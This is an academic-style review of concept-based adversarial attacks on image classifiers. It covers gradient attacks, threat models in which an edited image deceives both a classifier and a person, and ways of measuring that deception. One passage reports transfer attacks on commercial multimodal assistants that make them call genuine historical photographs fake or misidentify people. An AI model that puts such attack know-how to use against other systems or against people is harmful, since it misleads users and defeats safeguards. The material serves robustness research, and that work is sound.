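# Concept-based adversarial attacks that deceive both people and classifiers

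## Adversarial examples and what changes when the manipulation is a concept

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to cause a wrong judgement. In computer vision, the input is an image and the judgement is usually a classifier's label. Most research concerns pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. For example, an attacker adds noise to a picture of a panda, and the classifier labels it "gibbon" while a person still sees a panda. A concept-based adversarial attack manipulates a concept, meaning a property or category that a person can recognise and name. The attacker alters the heel of a shoe, the breed of a dog or the outline of a tumour, or generates a new picture altogether, and tries to make the result plausible rather than keep each pixel close to the original. Some attackers want to mislead only the classifier and have a human viewer find nothing wrong, while others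 want to mislead the viewer too.

Researchers took most of the vocabulary and mathematics for this work from the older study of pixel noise.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of these numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

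Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture logits of 3 for boot, 1 for sandal and 0 for T-shirt. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier predicts "boot".

### Gradient attacks

To train such a network, engineers adjust its weights to reduce a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. With the weights fixed, the same calculation can give the direction in which to change each pixel to make a chosen class more or less probable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a non-random change too small to see could alter a network's prediction almost at will. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

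The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) puts the attacker's task as a constrained problem. Given an original image $x$, a target class $t$ and a network with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, find the image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} L(\theta, x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^m.$$

Lowering the loss for $t$ raises the target's probability. The first constraint keeps the change within a budget $\epsilon$, and the second keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. An attack under such a budget is called a pixel-bounded attack. This version is targeted, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the classifier should give. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker maximises the loss for the true class.

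The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Budgets usually appear as fractions of 255, the number of steps in an 8-bit colour scale, so 8/255 lets each value change by about 0.03. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used both norms and conceded that neither perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

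The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against the sign of the gradient, then pulls any value that has strayed outside the permitted range back to its edge:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, t)\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the pulling back, or projection, and $k$ counts the steps. With three invented pixel values, a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.02, one step partway through an attack looks like this:

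| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Value after earlier steps | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Gradient of the loss for the target class | −1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| After a step of 0.02 against the sign | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| After projection | 0.53 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The changes to pixels 1 and 2 reach the budget, and pixel 3 reaches maximum brightness. The total change is now 0.03 in the L-infinity norm and about 0.044 in the L2 norm. An attacker repeats the step tens or thousands of times.

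Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a single step of size $\epsilon$, the fast gradient sign method. One network they tried misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They attributed this to networks behaving too much like linear functions, in which the small contributions of all the pixels add up. If a logit has an average gradient magnitude of 0.001 per value, then moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 in the direction that helps the attack shifts the logit by about 4.7, which is more than the boot's lead of 2 over the sandal in the example above. Carlini and Wagner got the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

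### Access and transfer

Computing that gradient requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs. This attacker can query the model many times and keep the changes to the input that help, or compute the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

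Adversarial examples transfer between models surprisingly often. Szegedy and colleagues saw this between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on different sets of images. Transfer improves when the attacker optimises against several models at once. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an image that fools five models is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth. They treated the human visual system as another black box, which lets an attacker target people with images computed on machines.

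### Encoders, decoders and latent spaces

Many recent attacks, both pixel-bounded and concept-based, use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called its code. The space of all such codes is called a latent space, and images with similar content tend to have codes that are close together. CLIP, a family of public encoders, places images and captions in the same space, so an attacker can move a photograph's code toward the code of another photograph or a phrase. The attacker maximises the similarity between the two codes instead of the class probability in the earlier formula, and can keep the same pixel budget.

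A decoder turns a code into an image. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. A generative network such as BigGAN is a decoder without an encoder. It takes 128 random numbers and a description of the class, and produces an image.

Decoders make concept edits practical. If we average the codes of a boot and a sandal, a good decoder turns the result into an image of one shoe with features of both, whereas averaging their pixels gives a double exposure with both shoes visible. The decoded image is a blur if the decoder is poor or if either shoe is unlike anything in its training data.

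### Adversarial training and the state of pixel-bounded attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train a classifier on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer alter its answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

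The inner part is the attack. For each training image $x$ with true label $y$, it finds the change $\delta$ within the permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer part trains the weights on those worst cases. The resulting classifier is robust only to changes in $S$, which in practice is nearly always defined by a norm bound. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

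Classifiers have become more robust since then, but robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best figures are 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, robust models lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points on unaltered ImageNet images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

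Attackers have moved on to multimodal language models, which power commercial assistants that accept images and text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only existing methods. They ran projected gradient descent against public CLIP encoders, mostly at 8/255, and sent the resulting images to commercial models. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the encoders would match them to the phrase "fake news", then asked the models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 declared them fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, though eight hand-picked photographs are a small sample. A larger test, with 90 pairings of public figures, also shows how much harder targeted attacks are. Four models failed to name the person in the picture 84% to 96% of the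 time, but named the person the attacker had chosen only 22% to 54% of the time.

Specialised methods do better. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 77.1% against ten frontier models, compared with 44.0% for an earlier method using the same public encoders. Increasing the models' reasoning effort did not reliably prevent the attacks. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying them, and up to 97% when they could first observe the attacked model's replies.

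These percentages are hard to interpret without the pixel budget. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested one attack at four budgets against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 pairs of images. Average success was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The largest budget is well above what researchers normally count as imperceptible. So pixel-bounded attacks work on current systems without inside knowledge, but success often requires visible noise.

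Even a classifier that resists adversarial examples has learned something narrower than human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) searched BigGAN's latent space for pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Other people's majority choice predicted a participant's answer 85% to 87% of the time. On the pictures generated from a classifier's disagreements with another, that classifier's label predicted the answer only 49% to 51% of the time.

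Part of that gap follows from the design. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the participant, so average agreement has to be about half. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap is smaller but still clear, and it occurs on images that no norm bound around a photograph would cover.

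### A noisy boot and a redrawn boot

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a boot. A pixel-bounded attacker changes all 150,528 values by up to 8/255 each until the label becomes "sandal". A person still sees a boot, perhaps a slightly grainy one. The picture is no more sandal-like than before, and the new label is wrong.

A concept-based attacker might alter an image of a boot by shortening the shaft, adding a dark gap near the toes, and flattening the heel. A person can point to each of these changes and may start to wonder what kind of shoe it is. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) produced a mild case. They dimmed the upper part of a boot and added a small black area, and their classifier took it for a sandal.

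Pixel norms do not reliably distinguish a boot with a visible edit from one with invisible noise. Darkening a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.7 is obvious and has an L2 norm of about 12.1, while invisible noise that uses the full 8/255 budget everywhere has an L2 norm of about 12.2. The L-infinity norm does separate them, since 0.7 is about 22 times the budget, but enforcing that budget would rule out every visible edit, harmless or not. A concept-based attack therefore needs a limit based on meaning or plausibility, such as requiring that the shoe look like one someone could sell or that the dog remain the same dog.

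Mistakes also become harder to define. Elsayed and colleagues count an image as misclassified if the model's label differs from the one people gave the original, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. That assumption fails if an attack redraws a boot so much that "sandal" may now be the right answer. Only people's judgements of the altered image can then determine whether the model is wrong.

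An attack can drop the pixel bound without being concept-based. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) set no norm limit. They started from a black image and changed one random pixel at a time, keeping each change that raised the target class's probability. ViT-B/16, a modern classifier, ended up with a median confidence of 99.6% in the target class, although the process had altered under 4% of the pixels and a person would see only scattered dots with no recognisable content.

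The line between concept manipulation and pixel noise is not sharp either. Elsayed and colleagues point to a picture of a cat that other researchers had perturbed so that a classifier would label it a computer even after rotation and rescaling. The perturbation had added features that look like parts of a computer.

### Two other subjects with similar names

Some attacks target concept-based explanation tools. Such a tool uses a small set of example images of a concept, such as stripes, to estimate how much that concept matters when a classifier labels an image as a zebra. The attack in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* alters those examples so that the tool reports that polka dots matter for zebras or that stripes do not. The classifier can still label zebras as before, but the attack misleads an auditor who reads the explanation.

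Other attacks target models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then derive the class, such as its species, from them. These models are appealing because the concepts serve as the reason for the answer. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, adapted projected gradient descent to change the class while keeping every concept prediction the same, in an image that looks identical to the original. Their attack succeeded on 57.4% of bird photographs, against 16.2% for the unmodified method, but the models had barely learned the bird concepts. On synthetic images of simple shapes, where the models had learned the concepts, the advantage shrank to about four points (35.5% against 31.4% in the easier version). The attack has "concept" in its name, but it is pixel-bounded and does not change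 the wings or beak of the bird in the picture.

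## The threat model when a person also judges the image

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and whom or what the attacker must deceive. An attacker who adds faint noise to a picture of a boot has to deceive only a classifier, though a person looking at the picture shouldn't notice the noise. An attacker who redraws the boot may also want to deceive the person, and must then choose changes that deceive both the person and the classifier.

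Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who would need invisible noise. They sorted attackers by what each may submit to a system and found that the role of the person involved differed in almost every case.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | None found | Must see no difference |
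| A given item with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter | Wants to watch the match and tolerates visible changes |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise worn by someone whom a face-recognition camera should keep out | A guard who must not become suspicious |
| Anything that carries certain content | A spam image with an advertisement | Has to be able to read the advertisement |
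| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Nobody is watching |

Gilmer and colleagues found no product or service where an attack depended on making the change to an image less visible, although some attackers would benefit because they could deny the attack more easily or use it for longer. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only within a limit set by a pixel norm.

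In the first four rows the person limits what the attacker can do, and in the last there is no person to satisfy. When a person is a second target, most parts of the threat model change:

| | Pixel-bounded attack | Concept-based attack on a classifier and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | A chosen label and a chosen impression on the viewer |
| Knowledge | The classifier's weights, its outputs or a substitute model | The same for the classifier, but only a general idea of what people find convincing |
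| Starting image | Usually a random test image | Often an image that the attacker selects or generates |
| Permitted change | Any change within a pixel norm | Changes to recognisable content, within a limit on meaning or plausibility |
| Who must be deceived | The classifier | The classifier and the person, by the same image |
| Test of success | Compare the new label with the original one | Check the classifier's label and ask people about the altered image |

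Concept-based attacks that target only the classifier combine the permitted changes in the right-hand column with the goal in the left-hand one.

The hardest part for an attacker who wants to deceive both a person and a classifier is knowing how the person will judge the image. The attacker can't compute a gradient through a human judge, such as a buyer or a security guard, and each trial on a person takes time and may give the attack away. The attacker therefore needs a stand-in for human judgement, usually a target image, which is a real picture that already makes the desired impression.

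### A seller, a price estimator and the buyers

Schneider and Apruzzese illustrate this threat model with a seller who lists a house or a car on an online marketplace that uses a neural network to estimate prices from photographs. The seller wants a higher estimate that buyers will think is fair. The seller starts with a photograph of the actual house and makes it look more like a picture of an expensive one, perhaps by adding light that could not occur in reality or by distorting the perspective.

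The seller profits fully only if the same picture both raises the model's price estimate and wins over buyers. Invisible noise could raise the estimate, but buyers would then see a modest house with a high price, while flattering light could win them over without changing the estimate.

In the other example, a search engine crawls a fashion seller's website and sorts the pictures by brand. The seller wants the search engine to mistake the product for one from an expensive, frequently searched brand. Buyers should find the product more appealing, but not complain later that it looks different from the picture. They should misjudge only how attractive the item is, because a buyer who also mistook the brand would probably return it.

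Schneider and Apruzzese turn this into three conditions. Let $x_O$ be the original image, $x_T$ the target image and $x_A$ the adversarial example:

1. The classifier assigns $x_A$ to the class of $x_T$.
2. The distance $\|f(x_A) - f(x_T)\|$ is small, so the result resembles the target.
3. The distance $\|f(x_O) - f(x_A)\|$ is below a limit $\eta$, so the result still resembles the original.

The function $f$ determines what "resembles" means. It can return the raw pixels, an autoencoder's code, the classifier's internal activations, or people's ratings of chosen characteristics. The choice matters because two pictures can produce identical activations in a classifier and still look very different to a person.

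In the experiments, $f$ returns raw pixels and the limit $\eta$ is an L2 norm. The test images are small pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and the method blends learned descriptions of two images. The experiments include no houses, prices or buyers, and nobody measured how people other than the researchers saw the results. The marketplace seller example describes a threat clearly, but the experiments support only the part about the classifier.

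### Suspicious and imperceptible changes

Schneider and Apruzzese argue that an attacker has reason to prefer a visible change because people sometimes check a classifier's work. Someone who sees an ordinary boot labeled "sandal" will find the error "astonishing" and suspect an attack. The operator may then clean the incoming images or retrain the network. If the picture is somewhat confusing, the same wrong label looks like an honest mistake.

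They extend the argument to the law. Sellers retouch photographs all the time, so it is hard to prove that a seller altered one to deceive a classifier, especially if a similar picture could occur naturally. People may instead blame the classifier for what looks like poor performance. This gives the attacker plausible deniability, meaning an innocent explanation that others cannot easily refute.

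A change to an image is imperceptible if people cannot see it, and unsuspicious if it gives them no reason to think something is wrong. The older literature tended to merge these two properties. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out that an imperceptible change is always unsuspicious, but an unsuspicious change can be visible. For example, people can see stickers on a stop sign but are used to ignoring them.

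Tong and colleagues tried to formalize suspicion. They divide an image into the foreground, where people tend to look, and the background. In one illustration, the attacker may change foreground pixels by up to 4/255 and background pixels by up to 20/255. The attack's objective also rewards images in which the foreground still attracts most of the attention, as predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of where people look. Gaze is a reasonable but weak clue to suspicion, because a buyer can look straight at a retouched heel and think nothing of it, or notice strange speckles in a corner and leave the page.

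Deniability also depends on who investigates. A moderator who has only the picture may accept that the misclassification was accidental. A buyer with the boot can compare it with the photograph, and a heel that exists only in the photograph is evidence against the seller, regardless of how any classifier labelled the image. Changes to light and perspective are therefore safer for the seller than changes to the product. Repetition also weakens the excuse, because accidental errors should not consistently favour the same seller.

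There is better support for the broader argument that deceiving only the machine is of little use to an attacker if a person will review the result. Gilmer and colleagues give three cases.

- At a checkpoint, an intruder has to pass as a particular authorised person. Patterned glasses might fool the face-recognition system, but a guard may compare the intruder with the photograph that the system returns. A good prosthetic disguise could deceive both.
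- A driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The misreading only guarantees that a person will look at the photograph. The driver would do better to hide the plate from camera and reviewer alike.
- A fraudster makes a cheque that a machine reads as a larger amount. A bank teller who examines it will see the mismatch and reverse the payment sooner. A traditional forgery may last longer.

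Gilmer and colleagues describe their cases as sketches. In each case, the better attack is an ordinary deception that needs no machine learning, which raises a difficulty for the marketplace example. A seller with a good photographer may get most of the benefit of an adversarial image from a flattering picture, and a price estimator trained on such pictures may well respond to it.

### Fooling the person first and adding noise afterwards

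Schneider and Apruzzese consider and reject a method that seems simpler, in which the seller first edits the picture until it persuades buyers, then adds faint noise until the classifier gives the desired answer. They want the finished picture to be one that could occur in normal use, which rules out computed noise. They also think pursuing both goals at once could produce better results.

Schneider and Apruzzese's case for realism is weaker against the two-step attack than against noise alone. An inexplicable label arouses suspicion because it doesn't match the picture. In the two-step attack, the person already sees a sandal and the noise only makes the classifier label it a sandal too, so the viewer has no reason to be suspicious. The noise could still expose the attack if an investigator later examines the pixels and finds a pattern that no camera or photo editor would leave. But a picture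 made by a decoder can also have telltale signs. Some of Schneider and Apruzzese's images are blurred or mix two garments, and they say the results often, but not always, look realistic.

They did not test whether joint optimisation gives better results than the two-step attack. It is unclear what it would gain against an undefended classifier, since noise within 8/255 hardly affects what a person sees and the two steps barely interfere with each other. If the marketplace uses adversarial training, or smooths images in a way that removes fine noise, the visible edit has to deceive the classifier as well as the buyer, so it makes sense to design it for both. The case for a single concept-based edit over the two-step attack is therefore strongest where the operator already defends against noise.

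### Three ways to deceive a person

"Fooling a person" can mean at least three things, and a study that measures one of them says little about the others.

**Unnoticed manipulation.** The person names the content correctly but does not notice that someone altered the image. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a test for this. Participants rate how modified an image looks, and the test compares the average rating $R_H$ for altered images $x'$ with the average for unaltered images $x$:

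$$\left|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\right| \le \Delta.$$

Fazlija and colleagues had 346 participants rate altered and unaltered images for signs of editing. An attack passes if the difference between the two sets of ratings is at most $\Delta$, which they set at 0.2. The comparison is necessary because people also doubt genuine photographs, and many pictures in ImageNet are old and have low resolution or odd lighting. The study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and all six failed. These attacks were designed to escape notice, so the result is strong evidence against the common assumption that they do. The study did not measure how many shoppers would notice, since shoppers do not rate pictures for signs of editing.

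A **wrong category judgement** occurs when a person assigns the image to a class other than its true class, such as calling a boot a sandal. To measure this, researchers need to know the true class and should let people answer "cannot tell", because someone who gives that answer has lost information but has not accepted a false category.

In a **shifted judgement**, the person's choices or ratings move in the attacker's direction without a full change of category. For example, a buyer might offer €310,000 for a house instead of €300,000 while still seeing it as the same kind of house. Elsayed and colleagues measured such a shift with pictures for which every available answer was wrong. They might show an aeroplane with noise computed for "dog", allow only the answers "cat" and "dog", and test whether the noise pushed people toward "dog". Even if it did, that would not show that anyone mistook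 the aeroplane for a dog.

These outcomes can occur separately. A buyer may notice that a photograph is retouched and still pay more, or see that an image has been edited and still call a badly forged sandal a sandal. Definitions in the literature sometimes exclude one another. Fazlija and colleagues require that people give the altered image the same label as the original. An attack that makes people see a sandal instead of a boot therefore fails their definition, although an attacker trying to deceive both people and a classifier might want that result.

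### When only one of them changes the answer

An attack can change the person's answer, the classifier's answer, both or neither. Whether an answer is wrong afterwards also depends on whether the true class has changed. In the table, the person and the classifier both answered correctly before the attack, and any new answer is the one the attacker wanted.

| Person's answer | Classifier's answer | If the true class is still the original one | If the true class is now the attacker's class |
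|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nobody is wrong | Both are wrong |
| Same | Changed | The classifier is wrong, as in a pixel-bounded attack | The person is wrong |
| Changed | Same | The person is wrong | The classifier is wrong, as in an invariance-based example |
| Changed | Changed | Both are wrong, and the joint attack succeeds | Nobody is wrong |

The third row contains the reverse of the usual adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based" for inputs whose true class changes while the network's response stays the same. These inputs expose a classifier's insensitivity to relevant changes, rather than the oversensitivity to irrelevant changes that makes it vulnerable to noise.

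In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) limited the norm of the change an attacker can make. Without a limit the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace an 8 with another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. They also required the altered image to belong to a recognisable class, so an image that people can no longer label goes into a "garbage class" and does not count.

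One automated attack on handwritten digits finds the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and copies some or all of the difference into the original. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. One version succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average in those successes. Another version, which could change every pixel by up to 0.4, succeeded on 37%. When one of the researchers who designed the attack edited digits by hand within the same limit, 88% succeeded. That limit is about thirteen times the usual 8/255, but digits are so simple that researchers had trained networks to withstand changes of that size.

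Those networks did worst. On images that people labeled differently after changes within the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and a robust model called Binary-ABS only 8%. Another network was proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any change up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images, but agreed with the labels people gave after the changes on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer thought that label was right.

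A single limit on L2 distance can't always separate harmless changes from those that alter what an image shows. Suppose that redrawing a boot as a sandal takes a distance of 15, while a harmless change to the background takes 20. A classifier that ignores every change up to 20 will still label the sandal a boot. One that ignores only changes below 15 may misclassify the boot when the background changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

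The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) changes an image by more than a set minimum while keeping the classifier's label correct. The image becomes coloured noise that people can no longer identify, but the classifier remains fully confident. In a pilot study with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% at the largest change, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 8% and 83% figures are based on only 12 judgements.

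People fail to recognise these pictures, and Tramèr and colleagues would put most of them in the garbage class. Random noise of the same size reduced human accuracy to 5%, so the attack has no special effect on people. Unusually, the classifier's answer stays the same even though nothing visible in the image supports it. Whether that answer is still "correct" is debatable, since the label describes a photograph that no one can recognise any more.

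### If everyone sees a sandal

The last row of the earlier table raises a problem for every claim that an attack deceives people. Suppose an attacker redraws a boot, and both the classifier and careful viewers with plenty of time label the result a sandal. Either the attack deceived both the viewers and the classifier, or it produced a picture of a sandal and they labeled it correctly.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three tests for a successful attack that researchers often treat as one. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the true class, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered image.

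| Test | Condition | Verdict on the redrawn boot |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x') \ne h(x)$ | Success: the label went from "boot" to "sandal" |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \ne c(x)$ | Success: the original was a boot |
| Error region | $h(x') \ne c(x')$ | Failure, if the new picture shows a sandal |

The tests agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true class. Pixel-bounded attacks usually meet the second condition, but concept-based attacks may violate it on purpose. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test because it is the only one that guarantees an actual mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that researchers usually cannot compute this test, because they rarely have true labels for altered inputs.

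Researchers can ask people for the correct labels when they study classifiers, but this becomes circular if the same people are the target. Elsayed and colleagues noted that if a mistake is defined as a deviation from human judgement, adversarial examples for humans are impossible. They compare the task to recognising prime numbers, where people in a hurry make many errors but the right answer doesn't depend on their judgement. For photographs, they use the corrupted-instance test, which treats the original image's label as the truth. This works because they target hurried viewers, and a person with unlimited time would still see the original class. The test fails when an attacker also targets careful viewers, because their judgement can no longer serve as the standard.

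*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) takes the opposite approach in a proposed contest. Attackers may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and defenders' models may answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack wins only if every human judge agrees on one class and the model confidently gives the other. If the judges disagree, the picture is invalid. If a bicycle is so well disguised that every judge and the model say "bird", the model has answered correctly. This rule makes it easy to decide who wins a prize, but it also makes deceiving the judges pointless, because their unanimous answer counts as correct.

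When both people and classifiers can be fooled, a fact outside the picture can settle the correct label. If a picture advertises a shoe and the parcel contains a boot, every viewer who expected a sandal was wrong, however carefully they looked. A biopsy can serve the same purpose for a medical scan, and the holder's identity does so for a passport photograph. Editing the picture cannot change these facts, because they concern the object it is supposed to show.

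If an attacker generates an image of a shoe that never existed, there is no real shoe to check the label against. If viewers see a sandal, "sandal" is a good description of the picture. They may still hold a false belief, such as that the shoe is for sale, but they have not made a category error. Handwritten digits are an intermediate case. A numeral on its own means whatever readers take it to mean, but one on a cheque also has to match the amount the payer agreed to. Researchers who report wrong category judgements therefore have to specify whether the judgements conflicted with an outside fact, the original label, or the judgement of other people who saw the image under better conditions.

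### From two error rates to a joint success rate

Suppose a study has settled what counts as an error, and reports that an attack deceived the classifier on 60% of images and people on 50%. The marketplace seller needs the share of images that deceived both, the joint success rate. The two figures do not determine it. If $a$ and $b$ are the separate error rates, the joint rate $j$ can lie anywhere in the range

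$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

If 60% of the images deceived the classifier and 50% deceived people, then between 10% and 50% deceived both. With 100 images, there are 110 errors in total, so at least 10 images must have deceived both. The maximum is 50, which occurs if every image that deceived people also deceived the classifier.

| Out of 100 images | Smallest overlap | Unrelated errors | Largest overlap |
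|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Only the classifier wrong | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the person wrong | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Neither wrong | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Error consistency $\kappa$ | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The bottom row is a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied to people and networks. They count the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, $c_{obs}$. They then calculate the share that two unrelated observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would reach by chance:

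$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

In the example, the accuracies are 40% and 50%, so chance agreement is 50%. With the largest possible overlap, observed agreement is 90% and $\kappa$ is 0.8.

In their experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The consistency between people and 16 standard networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks were more consistent with one another than people were. On black silhouettes, the average error rates were 25% for people and 46% for networks. Based on those averages alone, people and networks could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 25% of silhouettes, and the share would be about 11.5% if their errors were unrelated.

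None of these pictures was adversarial, so the results do not predict what an attacker could achieve. An attacker searches for images that both the person and the classifier get wrong, and may find them even if the two rarely err on the same ordinary images. But the results do show that one should not assume a large overlap in errors without measuring it.

The overlap matters less when one of the two rates is close to 100%. If added noise deceives the classifier on 95% of images and a visible edit deceives people on 50%, the joint rate is at least 45%, whichever images fail. This gives the two-step attack another advantage against an undefended system.

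A measured overlap between human and classifier errors can still mislead, because Geirhos and colleagues record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person wrongly says "sock" and a classifier wrongly says "sandal", they count as consistent, even though the seller wants both to say "sandal". Averaging over people also hides how the errors are distributed. A human error rate of 50% could mean that half the images deceive everyone or that every image deceives half the viewers. Either is acceptable to a seller who needs only one buyer, but the difference matters to an intruder who has to get past two guards.

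The simplest remedy is to show people the same images that the classifier judged and report the results for each image. Some studies show people only the images that already deceived the classifier. If the classifier failed on 60% of all images and half of those also deceive people, the joint rate (the share of all images that deceive both) is 30%. A reader who mistook the 50% for the joint rate would overstate the attack's success by two thirds.

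## Editing the colour, texture or attributes of one image

Some concept-based attacks start from a single photograph and change one property that a person could name, such as the colour of a car, the grain of a surface or the glasses on a face. The attacker wants the classifier to change its label while viewers still name the object correctly and notice nothing odd. Researchers usually call the result an unrestricted adversarial example, which means only that the attacker ignores pixel norms. Other limits still apply. Fazlija and colleagues start from an image $x$ with one correct label, which the classifier $f$ gets right, and require the altered image $x'$ to satisfy

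$$m(x') = m(x), \qquad f(x') \ne m(x').$$

Here $m(x)$ is the label that people give $x$ most often. This label must stay the same after the edit, and the classifier must assign the edited image a different one. The edited image must also look about as genuine as unaltered ones. The attacker may still limit the change with a norm on something other than pixels, such as a latent code. Images generated from scratch fall outside the definition because they have no original for comparison.

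### A hue shift, step by step

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, relied on what psychologists call the shape bias: people tend to name an object by its shape rather than its colour. They convert an image from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 and back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, and value is the largest of the three original numbers. The attacker adds one shift to the hue of every pixel and another to every saturation, and leaves value alone:

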